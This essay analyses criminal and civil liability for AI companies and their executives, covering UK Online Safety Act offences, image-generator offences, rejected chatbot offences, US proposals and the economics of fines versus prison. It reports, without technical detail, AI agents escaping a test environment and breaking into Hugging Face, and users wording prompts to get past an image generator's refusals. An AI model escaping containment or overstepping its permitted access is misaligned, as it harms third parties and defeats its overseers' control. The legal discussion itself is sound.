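The mental element of a crime is what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind. Suppose a company sells an image generator and customers use it to make fake nude pictures of real people. The company acted with intent if it built the tool for that purpose. It had knowledge if it knew what customers were doing, and it was reckless if it saw the risk and unreasonably went ahead. It was negligent if a careful company would have prevented the harm, regardless of what this one thought. Under strict liability, its state of mind doesn't matter.

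Because a company has no mind of its own, a court has to look at what particular people in it thought, or judge the company by the precautions it took.

### Silence and lies

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company commits an offence if it fails to answer an information request from Ofcom, whatever its reasons. It has a defence if it couldn't reasonably have answered in time and has since taken all reasonable steps to do so. A false answer is a crime only if the company knew it was false in an important respect or was reckless about whether it was. Encrypting or destroying information is a crime only if the company intended to keep it from Ofcom.

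A court can only fine a company or manager for failing to provide information, but it can imprison a person for up to two years for providing false information, or for encrypting or destroying information.

Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager in its answer. That manager commits an offence if the company breaks the rules on information and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. This standard is close to negligence. An employee who gives Ofcom a false answer is guilty only if they knew or suspected it was false, but the named manager can go to prison for not doing enough to prevent the false answer. Managers have a defence if they didn't know that the company had named them.

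This offence has a gap, because a company that ignores the request completely never names a manager who could be prosecuted. Ofcom would have to use a more general rule in the Act, which makes an officer guilty of the company's offence if the officer consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. Consent means agreeing to the offence, and connivance means knowing about it and letting it happen. Neglect requires less, because a director can be guilty without knowing about the offence if it resulted from the director's failure to do the job properly.

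### Ofcom has to choose between a fine and a prosecution

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, no one can prosecute a company for ignoring an information request if Ofcom has already fined it for the same failure, or if a court has ordered business disruption measures over it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, by contrast, prosecution follows when a fine has failed. The Act also requires that, before any prosecution, Ofcom has sent a provisional notice and then a final decision ordering the company to answer, and that the deadline in that decision has passed.

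Ofcom's £20,000 fine on 4chan in October 2025 therefore ruled out prosecuting 4chan for ignoring those two requests. It would also have ruled out prosecuting a named manager. Ofcom could start again with a new request, but it can't prosecute over the old ones, even if the fine goes unpaid.

The rule protects companies from double punishment. It also forces Ofcom to decide early whether a company is likely to pay, because a fine rules out prosecution even if a foreign company ignores it.

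### Defying a final decision

The Act's other disobedience offence covers orders in Ofcom's final decisions. When the Act became law in 2023, the offence applied to orders about certain duties to protect children and about child sexual abuse material. A company that disobeys such an order "without reasonable excuse" commits a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine or both.

The government first planned to make managers liable only over information requests. In January 2023 nearly 50 MPs from the governing party and others backed an amendment to extend liability to failures to protect children, according to vLex's *Online Safety Bill*, and the government agreed to expand the offences. The MPs' amendment would have punished managers when a service broke its safety duties, but the final Act generally requires the company to defy Ofcom first. RPC's *Criminal Liability for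 Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* says the Act doesn't create "wholesale criminal liability" for directors.

The Act doesn't define a reasonable excuse. A company might have one if an order required a change that only its software supplier could make and the supplier refused. Disagreeing with Ofcom is unlikely to be enough, since a company can appeal against the decision. The offence covers orders to take steps, so failing to pay a fine isn't a crime under it.

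### Intimate images and the 48-hour duty

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added intimate images to this list from 29 June 2026. Online services and search engines must have systems designed to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them.

News reports made the new liability sound stricter than it is. New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) reported a government warning that executives might be personally liable if their platforms failed to remove images within 48 hours. Missing the deadline is a breach of a civil duty, though, and several things have to happen before an executive can face trial:

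1. Ofcom investigates, sends a provisional notice and considers the company's reply.
2. Ofcom issues a final decision that orders the company to take particular steps.
3. The company fails to take them and has no reasonable excuse.
4. A prosecutor proves that an officer consented to this failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect.

The first two steps took Ofcom about a year in the case of the porn site Xgroovy. If an order concerns intimate images, Ofcom must designate it as one whose breach is a crime.

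Executives could be liable for failing to comply with an Ofcom enforcement decision, as Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). The Act covers officers of foreign companies, but Henrietta Ronson, a lawyer quoted by New Law Journal, expects the measure to be "more symbolic than substantive" because many decision-makers live abroad.

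### China's crime of refusing to correct

China has had a similar offence since November 2015. Article 286-1 of its Criminal Law applies to internet service providers that fail to meet their legal duties to keep their networks secure. The regulator must first order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses and serious consequences follow, such as the mass spread of illegal information or a damaging leak of users' data, a court can imprison the people responsible for up to three years and fine the company.

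The UK offence is complete as soon as the company disobeys without a reasonable excuse, even if nobody is harmed. In China, the prosecutor must show both a refusal and a serious result. China's top court and prosecution office set thresholds for these results in 2019, such as leaking 500 records of people's locations or communications, or letting 200 illegal videos spread.

The 2019 rules also require courts to consider whether the regulator's order had a legal basis, whether its instructions and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to comply. Ability to comply would be important for AI, because a company can delete a video on request but may not know how to stop a model from ever producing a certain kind of answer.

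One reason disobedience offences suit AI systems is that directors choose whether to carry on after reading an order, even though the company may not have chosen what its system did. Prosecutors can also use the dated order as evidence of what the company knew. These offences do not help when the first incident is itself catastrophic, because there is no earlier order to disobey.

### Tools for making intimate images

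Conduct offences can apply even if no order has been issued. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Parliament had already made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, and those provisions took effect in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

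The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think that the supplier made or supplied the tool for that use, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the supplier intended. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs clearly meets this test, whatever its owner claims to have intended.

A general image generator is a harder case. Suppose it refuses most requests for nude pictures, but users find a wording that gets past the refusals. A jury might decide that nobody would regard the generator as a tool for making intimate images. Otherwise, the company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent intimate images from being made without consent. This burden is heavier than for Ofcom's information offences, where a company only has to produce enough evidence to raise a defence and the prosecutor must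 then disprove it.

An officer is also guilty if the company committed the offence with the officer's consent or connivance. Neglect is enough under the Online Safety Act, but not here. A director who never asks what the company's app does might therefore avoid liability for this offence, but might face prison if the same inattention led the company to defy Ofcom. Directors who personally helped make or supply the tool can be guilty in their own right.

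A separate offence covers making, supplying or possessing a tool that generates child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. People who possess or supply such a tool have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it, but people who make one don't. The offence's targets include AI models optimised to produce this material, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

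### The chatbot offences that the Commons rejected

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to create a much broader set of criminal offences, proposed by Baroness Kidron, an independent member. She had met the parents of Sewell Setzer, a boy who killed himself after, by her account, a chatbot encouraged him to. She argued that families had nowhere to go for help because the police don't treat a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue.

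Her proposed offences included creating or supplying a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, and supplying one without assessing that risk. The maximum sentence for both was five years, and the text that Parallel Parliament reproduces includes no mental element for either.

Read literally, the first of these would have made almost every large AI developer a criminal, because determined users can get nearly any chatbot to produce something of the kind at least once. English courts usually presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind for a serious crime, so they might have added that requirement, but developers couldn't have known in advance which mental state the courts would choose. The offence of skipping a risk assessment is much easier to apply, since it concerns what a company's staff did or didn't do.

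The Commons rejected the proposals on 14 April. Sarah Jones, the minister, argued that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots (Parallel Parliament). She added that rules under the Online Safety Act would apply to companies abroad and could cover products missing from Kidron's text, such as image generators and AI toys. Two days later the Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

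Ministers instead gained a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. The Act had not covered chatbots that don't search the web, connect users with each other or generate pornography. Kidron objected that the promised regulations wouldn't give parents and children any means of redress.

Before the Crime and Policing Bill became law, Parliament removed a proposed offence of developing chatbots that generate prohibited content. Some commentary still lists it as a new offence, including *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co.

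### Bills and proposals in the US

The heaviest sentence proposed so far is in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, reported that individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate, but the office didn't explain how it would work.

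The office's summary defines superintelligence to include systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". This definition depends on a system's abilities, whatever its developer intended, so a developer might learn that its model met the definition only after training and testing it. The summary doesn't make clear what mental state the bill requires for a crime. If no knowledge were required, a developer could be guilty of a crime it discovered through careful testing, but a knowledge requirement would let developers protect themselves by not testing. Recklessness would be a better standard because it covers a company that sees a serious risk and trains the model anyway.

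The same month, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a different kind of law. It would let prosecutors charge a company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system if the system took part in a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. Uthmeier's office is investigating how the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 used ChatGPT. The office says he asked it about firearms, and about when and where the campus would be busy.

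The office released no full text and didn't specify what a company must have known or intended, which would determine how far the law reaches. A chatbot answers an enormous number of ordinary questions about guns and opening hours, and the company usually can't tell which user is planning a murder. Under strict liability, the company would be guilty whenever one of those users was. If the law required knowledge, it would cover only companies that had seen clear signs of a planned attack and done nothing, and there may be very few of those.

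### A crime of preventable harm

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a person had done this, prosecutors could have charged them with computer crimes, which typically require the break-in to be intentional and knowingly unauthorised. But no OpenAI employee had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and a court can't convict an AI agent because it isn't a person.

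*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system, but would not have to prove what the system knew or intended. Internal use would count as deployment, so a company could still be liable if the accident happened during a test.

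The company could then avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in which the defendant carries the burden of proof. He borrows the structure from a 2023 UK law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The company has the evidence about its own safeguards, so he thinks the company should have to produce it.

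A simpler alternative, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, is to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own. This would resemble the US rule that a company is generally guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. Slabe objects that Diamantis's approach would ignore how careful the company had been. The court would also still have to find a guilty mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove.

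Slabe also rejects strict liability, at least for crimes. He argues that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and might deter useful work. US courts, however, have accepted something close to strict liability for individuals in narrow fields. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a food company's president for violations he hadn't personally committed, because he had the authority to prevent them. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

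Slabe's version applies to a defendant that "developed and deployed" the system, which could exclude a business that runs an agent built on another firm's model. A jury would also have to decide which precautions were reasonable in a field where even experts disagree about what works. Nobody has introduced it as a bill.

The mental element an offence requires also affects a company's incentive to look for risks. If the offence requires recklessness, a developer that tests its models thoroughly and records every alarming result gives prosecutors the evidence they need, while one that tests little can say it never saw the risk. A negligence standard removes the advantage of testing little, because failing to test is itself careless.

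### Managers guilty of the company's crime, and the reverse

Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a manager can be guilty of an intimate-image offence that the company committed. Section 250, in a different part of the Act, also makes a company guilty of offences its managers commit.

| Rule | Who commits the crime | Who else is guilty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | The company | An officer | The officer consented, connived or was neglectful |
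| 2026 Act, image generators | The company | An officer | The officer consented or connived |
| 2026 Act, section 250 | A senior manager | The company | The manager was acting within actual or apparent authority |

English courts used to convict a company of most serious crimes only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant almost nobody below the board. A 2023 law replaced this test for fraud and other economic crimes with a wider one that covers senior managers. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm CMS, explains that section 250 of the Act has applied the wider test to every crime since 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, whatever their title.

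Suppose the head of one division at a large company orders staff to break into a competitor's servers to copy an AI model. Under the old test, the company could have argued that the division head wasn't its directing mind. Now the company is probably guilty too. Good compliance procedures are no defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026), and the company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

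Section 250 doesn't send anyone else to prison, because the manager in this example was already guilty and a court can only fine the company. It also wouldn't cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Under Section 250, a company can be guilty only if a human manager has committed a crime, and agents carried out that break-in without any manager telling them to attack anyone.

### Personal fines and bans on holding office

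Regulators can also punish managers without a criminal trial. In July 2022, China's internet regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each (about $150,000). That was the maximum for an individual under the Personal Information Protection Law, but only about one eight-thousandth of the company's fine.

The same law lets regulators temporarily bar the people responsible for a serious breach from serving as directors, senior managers or data protection officers. The regulator announced no such ban for Cheng or Liu. A ban could have hurt them far more than the fines, since it would have removed them from the company they ran.

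The US Federal Trade Commission used another personal measure against James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company that had exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. Under its January 2023 order, if he becomes a senior officer responsible for security at another business that holds data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a security programme.

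The UK has also begun to use personal liability for online content. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists measures against senior managers of platforms that don't act on illegal content about knives and other weapons. When ministers announced the idea in 2024, they proposed fines of up to £10,000 for individual executives. British courts can also ban people from running companies for up to 15 years, but the main rule for crimes in company management requires a conviction first.

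A personal fine or ban is easier to impose than a prison sentence because the regulator doesn't have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The regulator may also have to prove less about the person's state of mind. China's data law, for example, lets regulators fine whoever was directly responsible for a breach without having to show that the person intended it.

### What EU countries can add

The EU AI Act contains no criminal penalties, but it does not prevent countries from making violations of the Act a crime under their own laws.

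Italy has already gone further with Law 132 of 2025, which made it a crime to spread AI-generated or altered images, video or voices of a person without their consent, if the material could deceive people and cause unjust harm. The sentence is one to five years in prison. The law also authorised the government to write new offences for failing to adopt safety measures when producing, selling or professionally using AI systems. These would cover intentional and negligent failures, but only those that put lives or national security in real danger. An Italian developer could then commit a crime even if no harm occurred and no regulator's order was broken.

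The GDPR provides for administrative fines and lets each country add criminal penalties, so the consequences for a manager depend on the country where a case begins. noyb's complaint against Clearview's managers relies on an Austrian provision that carries up to a year in prison for certain unlawful uses of personal data. The prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to profit unlawfully or to harm someone, which a GDPR fine doesn't require.

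## Fines or prison for officers: the arguments

The economic argument for sending corporate officers to prison starts from the limits of fines:

1. A fine deters a breach only if it is at least as large as the gain divided by the chance of a sanction.
2. That amount can exceed the legal maximum, or everything the company owns.
3. Shareholders bear the fine, while the officers who decided on the breach may lose nothing.
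4. A company or insurer can cover a fine on an officer, but nobody can serve a prison term for someone else.
5. Some breaches therefore need personal criminal liability.

Suppose a developer gains $1 billion by skipping safety work on a new AI model and has a 5% chance of being fined. Only a fine of at least $20 billion would make the breach unprofitable. If the developer's annual turnover is $50 billion and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. The expected fine is 5% of that, or $75 million, which leaves the developer $925 million better off on average.

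### When no fine is large enough

The fine needed to deter a crime may be more than the company can pay, a problem Coffee (1981) called the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of conviction. Deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, which it can't pay. Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence, because a company that can't pay $500,000 is no more afraid of owing $5 million. Coffee thought such low odds of conviction were realistic, since many victims of corporate crime never find out about it. Job applicants screened out by a biased algorithm may also never find out.

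In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. His corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility can't lose more than it has, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely. An AI start-up with a powerful model and little money has similar incentives.

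In the worked example, though, the legal cap keeps the fine far below what the developer could pay. A company with $50 billion in turnover could probably raise $20 billion by borrowing or selling shares. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a possible second-best sanction both when an offender has too little money and when a statute keeps fines too low. But a legislature can raise a cap and pay for more inspectors.

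| Cap on fines | Largest fine on turnover of $50 billion | Chance of a sanction needed to offset a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (EU AI Act, most duties) | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| 7% (EU AI Act, prohibited practices) | $3.5 billion | 29% |
| 10% (UK Online Safety Act) | $5 billion | 20% |
| 40% (no current law) | $20 billion | 5% |

These figures assume the regulator always imposes the maximum, so the real chances would have to be higher. Even so, for a rich company, the argument so far supports higher caps and better detection at least as much as it supports prison.

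Coffee gives reasons to doubt that enormous fines would work in practice. A company that pays one may lay off staff who had nothing to do with the breach, and may raise its prices if it has few competitors. Judges know this and tend to impose far less than the law allows. Very large penalties also push innocent companies to settle. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $30 million claim would lose $3 million on average in court, so settling for $2.5 million is cheaper.

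He proposed making companies pay the largest fines in newly issued shares. A developer worth $500 billion could pay $20 billion by giving the state new shares equal to 4% of the total. The cash would stay in the business, so staff and customers would suffer less, and managers who own shares would lose along with other shareholders. This could suit AI developers, because investors may value them at many times their revenue. The EU AI Act's turnover caps would still rule out a fine that large.

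Making companies liable to victims also puts more money at stake, although a company with $1 billion still can't pay for $50 billion of damage. A model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make all the frontier developers behind a system jointly liable for the harm it causes, without victims having to prove fault. A developer that published a model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

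In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell considers requiring companies to hold enough assets or buy insurance before they start a risky activity. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see what precautions a company takes, but discourages it otherwise. An insurer can check a factory's sprinklers much more easily than it can check a model for hidden dangerous behaviour.

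### Owners pay, officers decide

Even a large fine on a company may not deter the employee who decides whether to break the law. In one of Coffee's examples, a crime has a 40% chance of detection, presumably too high a risk for the company. A middle manager may commit it anyway if he has a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target, because a fine on the company costs him little.

Chicago School economists reply that a company facing a large enough fine will control its own staff. It already supervises them, and it can often dismiss someone on mere suspicion, which would never be enough for a court.

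*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) uses a numerical example to show why dismissal may be too weak a threat. An employee can take care, at a personal cost of $2,000, or not. Care reduces the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%, which saves $15,000 on average, so it is worthwhile. After an accident, the company can at most withhold the employee's pay of $32,323. The employee can then expect to end up with $30,000 by taking care and $31,030 by not taking care, and so chooses not to.

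Suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. Taking care is still worth $30,000 to the employee, but being careless is now worth only $28,000. The company also gains, because its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. The same reasoning supports prison when taking everything a person owns would still be too small a penalty.

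Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even the heads of most corporations had several million dollars. Tsetis (2026) points out in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that AI leaders can stand to make billions. Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, thinks this makes their lack of personal risk indefensible. Such earnings also mean that a personal fine could take far more from them than from an ordinary manager, but dismissal hardly threatens a founder who controls the board.

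None of these economic arguments supports replacing fines on the company with prison for its officers. Coffee wanted to punish both the company and the officers, and Polinsky and Shavell would keep the company liable for harm regardless of fault. If the law punished only the officers, the company could keep its gain and replace them.

### Reimbursement and insurance

A personal fine would be a simpler way to make officers bear some of the cost, but companies often reimburse their managers for fines and legal expenses. Whelan (2022), in *Reforming the European Commission's Enforcement of Cartel Law*, wants to let the Commission fine individuals for their part in cartels, but accepts that reimbursement is a drawback.

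A company can also soften a prison sentence by paying for lawyers, supporting the officer's family and keeping a job open. It may also have to offer higher salaries to officers who risk prison. But a higher salary doesn't weaken deterrence the way reimbursing a fine does, because the officer gets the money regardless and goes to prison only if convicted.

A legislature could ban companies from reimbursing officers' fines, although a company might disguise the repayment as a bonus the next year. A ban on an officer running companies is harder to get around, because the company can replace the lost salary but not the position. Prison is therefore not the only penalty that a company can't bear for an officer, so the economic argument for prison needs a further reason to prefer a criminal sanction to a civil one.

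### What a conviction expresses

One such reason doesn't depend on deterrence. Slabe argues that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did, while damages only move money between two parties. A court can also add orders, such as withdrawing a model or putting the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme. In *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, Braithwaite (1982) argues more broadly against relying on economic incentives alone. He also argued that deterrence and rehabilitation, though largely discredited as ways of controlling common crime, had considerable force against corporate crime.

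Condemnation is a reason to convict someone, but not necessarily to imprison them. Slabe's own proposed offence applies only to companies. Supporters of prison can answer that a company feels no shame, and that the public may see little difference between a company paying a criminal fine and paying a civil one. Coffee agreed that losing social status matters much less to a company than to a person.

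A conviction also carries less stigma if the law uses it for minor breaches. In 2010 the Law Commission for England and Wales, which advises on law reform, proposed reserving criminal law for seriously reprehensible conduct that deserves the stigma, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2010). One of its tests was whether a court could ever justifiably imprison someone for a first offence. Hiding evidence that a model helps people build weapons would probably pass that test, but filing a report late would not. Tombs and Whyte, in *Corporate or criminal?*, objected that the law already failed to hold corporations to account and that the proposals would make this worse.

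### Harder to prove, so rarer

The chance of a sanction matters for prison as it does for fines, and prison is probably less likely than a fine. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt what particular people did and, for most offences, what they knew. In the getAbstract Journal interview *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee said that large companies spread decisions across a bureaucracy, which makes it hard to show that one person was responsible. If a regulator detects 5% of breaches and one in five of those leads to prison, the chance that a breach leads to prison is 1%.

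Coffee's example of a manager who can win a foreign arms contract only by paying a bribe shows how much the odds of punishment matter. Suppose conviction would be three times as bad for him as dismissal. If he has a 25% chance of conviction for paying and a 75% chance of dismissal for refusing, the two threats are equal. If a prison term made conviction ten times as bad as dismissal, but the chance of it fell to 5%, he would do better to pay the bribe.

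Coffee assumed that managers rarely profit directly from crimes they commit for their company. This is less true of executives who own a lot of the company's shares. If releasing a model early makes an executive's shares worth $50 million more, a 1% chance of prison offsets that only for someone who considers prison as bad as losing $5 billion. Many people wouldn't trade freedom for money in this way and might refuse to take the risk at all. But prison won't necessarily work where a fine has failed.

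Supporters can reply that prosecution adds to civil fines instead of replacing them. Coffee notes that prosecutors can use the same evidence against a company and its officers, and that defendants have an incentive to incriminate each other in return for lighter sentences. This works only if the law allows both sanctions, which the UK's rule on ignored information requests does not.

Another objection to prison is its cost. A fine moves money from a company to the state, while prison uses up public money and the prisoner's working time. Trials are expensive too. Jeremy Horder, who led the Law Commission's project, described civil penalties as quicker and cheaper, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Scrap low-level criminal offences in regulatory fields, says Law Commission*. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, concluded that the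 state should rely on financial penalties as far as it can. Prison makes sense when the fine needed to deter someone is more than they own.

The threat of prison costs the state least when the state rarely has to carry it out. In Shavell's (1987) model in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, a court with perfect information would never have to imprison anyone, because everyone the threat could deter would obey. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result with a rule that punishes only employees who fall below a set standard of care, because employees can avoid any risk of prison by meeting the standard.

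Courts make mistakes, so some careful people would go to prison and others would avoid useful work out of fear. These harms probably matter more than the expense of imprisonment, because the state is unlikely ever to imprison more than a few AI executives, and housing them would cost very little compared with a $1 billion breach.

### Who takes the blame

Coffee thought that most corporate crime started with lower and middle managers, whose superiors demanded results without asking how they got them. If the law punished only individuals, senior managers could use their subordinates as scapegoats, express shock and keep demanding the same results. At an AI developer, the scapegoat might be a junior compliance officer who signed a risk assessment after a more senior manager had cut testing time.

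The law can reduce this danger by deciding in advance who is responsible. The UK's rule on named managers does this for answers to Ofcom, but the company chooses the manager. A rule that made the chief executive personally responsible for the decision to release a model would give the company less choice over who is liable. But it could also lead a court to convict a chief executive whose staff had hidden the test results. Such a rule would need a defence for officers who couldn't have prevented the breach, like the one US courts allow.

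### Whether people stop writing things down

Executives who fear prison may tell staff to raise concerns by phone or through lawyers, or may run fewer tests. A memo warning that a model helps users plan attacks could save lives, but prosecutors could also use it to convict an executive who read it and did nothing.

Regulators depend heavily on what AI companies tell them. Slabe reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Slabe also cites a legal analysis that found the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. If a review like Anthropic's could lead to prison for a manager, some company lawyers would probably advise against doing one.

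Tsetis believes personal liability has the opposite effect. He used to run a company that sold hair-growth supplements, and he says his legal responsibility for their safety made him look for risks that weren't on any checklist. He also made sure problems reached him before his staff could play them down. This is one businessman's account of his own conduct. The effect probably also depends on a negligence standard, under which leaders gain nothing by not asking.

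Fines can discourage openness too. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms as a whole might discourage them from monitoring their own people for misconduct. The law can protect openness under either system, for example by barring prosecutors from using a prompt incident report against the person who made it.

### Foreign executives and political prosecutors

Foreign executives are hard to prosecute, so the lawyer quoted by New Law Journal expected little from the UK's new liability over intimate images. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the US would be unlikely to hand over an executive who had broken a duty that exists only in UK law.

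Prison is often hardest to use against the officers of companies that ignore fines, where regulators most need an alternative. An arrest warrant can make travel risky, but this matters most to executives of international companies. Regulators can usually collect fines from those companies anyway. The anonymous owner of a small porn site may never need to visit the country that issued the warrant.

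Prosecutors may also misuse the threat of prison. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, supports jailing executives who let dangerous models operate unchecked, and thinks existing laws cover the damage AI causes. But he worries that the current US Justice Department would threaten an AI company with prosecution to extract a payment, then drop the case. He adds that the law extends beyond that department. The threat of prison would make this abuse easier, because executives can spend their company's money to protect their own freedom.

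### How AI changes the balance

The size of the possible harm is the best reason to treat AI differently from other industries. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress from Rep. Trahan's office, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI system could do much more damage than that, and beyond some point no developer could pay for the damage.

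An offence meant to prevent a disaster has to cover conduct that comes before it, as the US bill to ban superintelligence would. A UK bill drafted by the non-profit ControlAI would also create criminal offences to support a ban on AI systems that could override the authorities in ways that seriously damage national security. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

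Harm from an AI system is often hard to trace to one person's decision, which weakens the case for prison. A model may have learned a dangerous behaviour from data that nobody examined, and a different company may have connected it to the software that did the damage. Convicting the wrong person is less likely if the crime is something an officer did, such as falsifying a test result, than if it depends on what a model did months later.

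Many AI duties are also vague, so a crime of taking too few precautions would leave officers guessing what counted as enough. The Law Commission thought regulatory crimes should require proof of fault, and that criminal law should generally not be used against businesses that had made real efforts to comply (Mondaq's *Law Commission Consults On Alternatives To Criminal Prosecutions In Regulatory Contexts*).

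The small number of leading developers supports arguments both for and against prison terms. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a House bill that would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A regulator could watch so few companies closely. If this raised the chance of a sanction in the worked example from 5% to 67%, the 3% cap would be enough without prison terms. But everyone in such a small industry would hear about a single conviction, which strengthens the case for prison.

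### The best case on each side

Prison is easiest to justify for a senior officer who knows that a system could do enormous harm and releases it anyway, at a company that could never pay for the damage. No fine on the company can match the possible harm, and the officer may become very rich if nothing goes wrong. Most people would also agree that such conduct deserves condemnation. Tsetis similarly wouldn't punish executives for every failure, but would hold them liable for knowingly releasing dangerous systems, ignoring their safety teams or hiding problems. He doesn't say whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

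Opponents of criminal penalties can agree that a reckless officer deserves prison and still doubt that the law would ever imprison one. To prove what the officer knew, prosecutors would usually need written warnings, and the offence would discourage people from writing them. A legislature could instead raise the caps on fines, hire more investigators and ban reckless officers from running companies. Fines and bans require only the civil standard of proof, and these measures would probably give engineers less reason to keep quiet.

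### Prison only for lying and defiance

A third position is to use fines for ordinary breaches and keep prison for people who lie to a regulator, destroy evidence or defy a final order. The UK government's original plan, which The Verge's *UK threatens tech execs with jail time* reported in 2022, came close to this because it would have jailed managers only over information requests.

Under this approach, prison makes fines work better. Suppose that in the worked example the regulator has a 67% chance of proving the breach if the developer answers its questions honestly, but only a 5% chance if it lies. The expected fine is about $1 billion if the developer is honest, which cancels the gain, and lying cuts it to $75 million, saving the developer more than $900 million. The EU AI Act's 1% cap on fines for false information would be $500 million for this company, and it would pay only if the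 regulator discovered the lie. The officer who signs the answer would probably receive little of the $900 million, so the threat of prison is more likely to deter them.

This approach also avoids several objections to prison. People don't need to guess what honesty requires, and the prosecutor doesn't have to explain why a model behaved as it did. Reporting bad news becomes the safe choice, because only lying about it is a crime. A company could still scapegoat a junior employee who signed an answer that superiors had written, so the offence has to cover anyone who knowingly supplied or approved the false facts.

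A regulator could also punish defiance with fines alone. The kill switch bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations, and up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order. But a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours. It shouldn't be able to keep a dangerous system running for another day by paying that amount.

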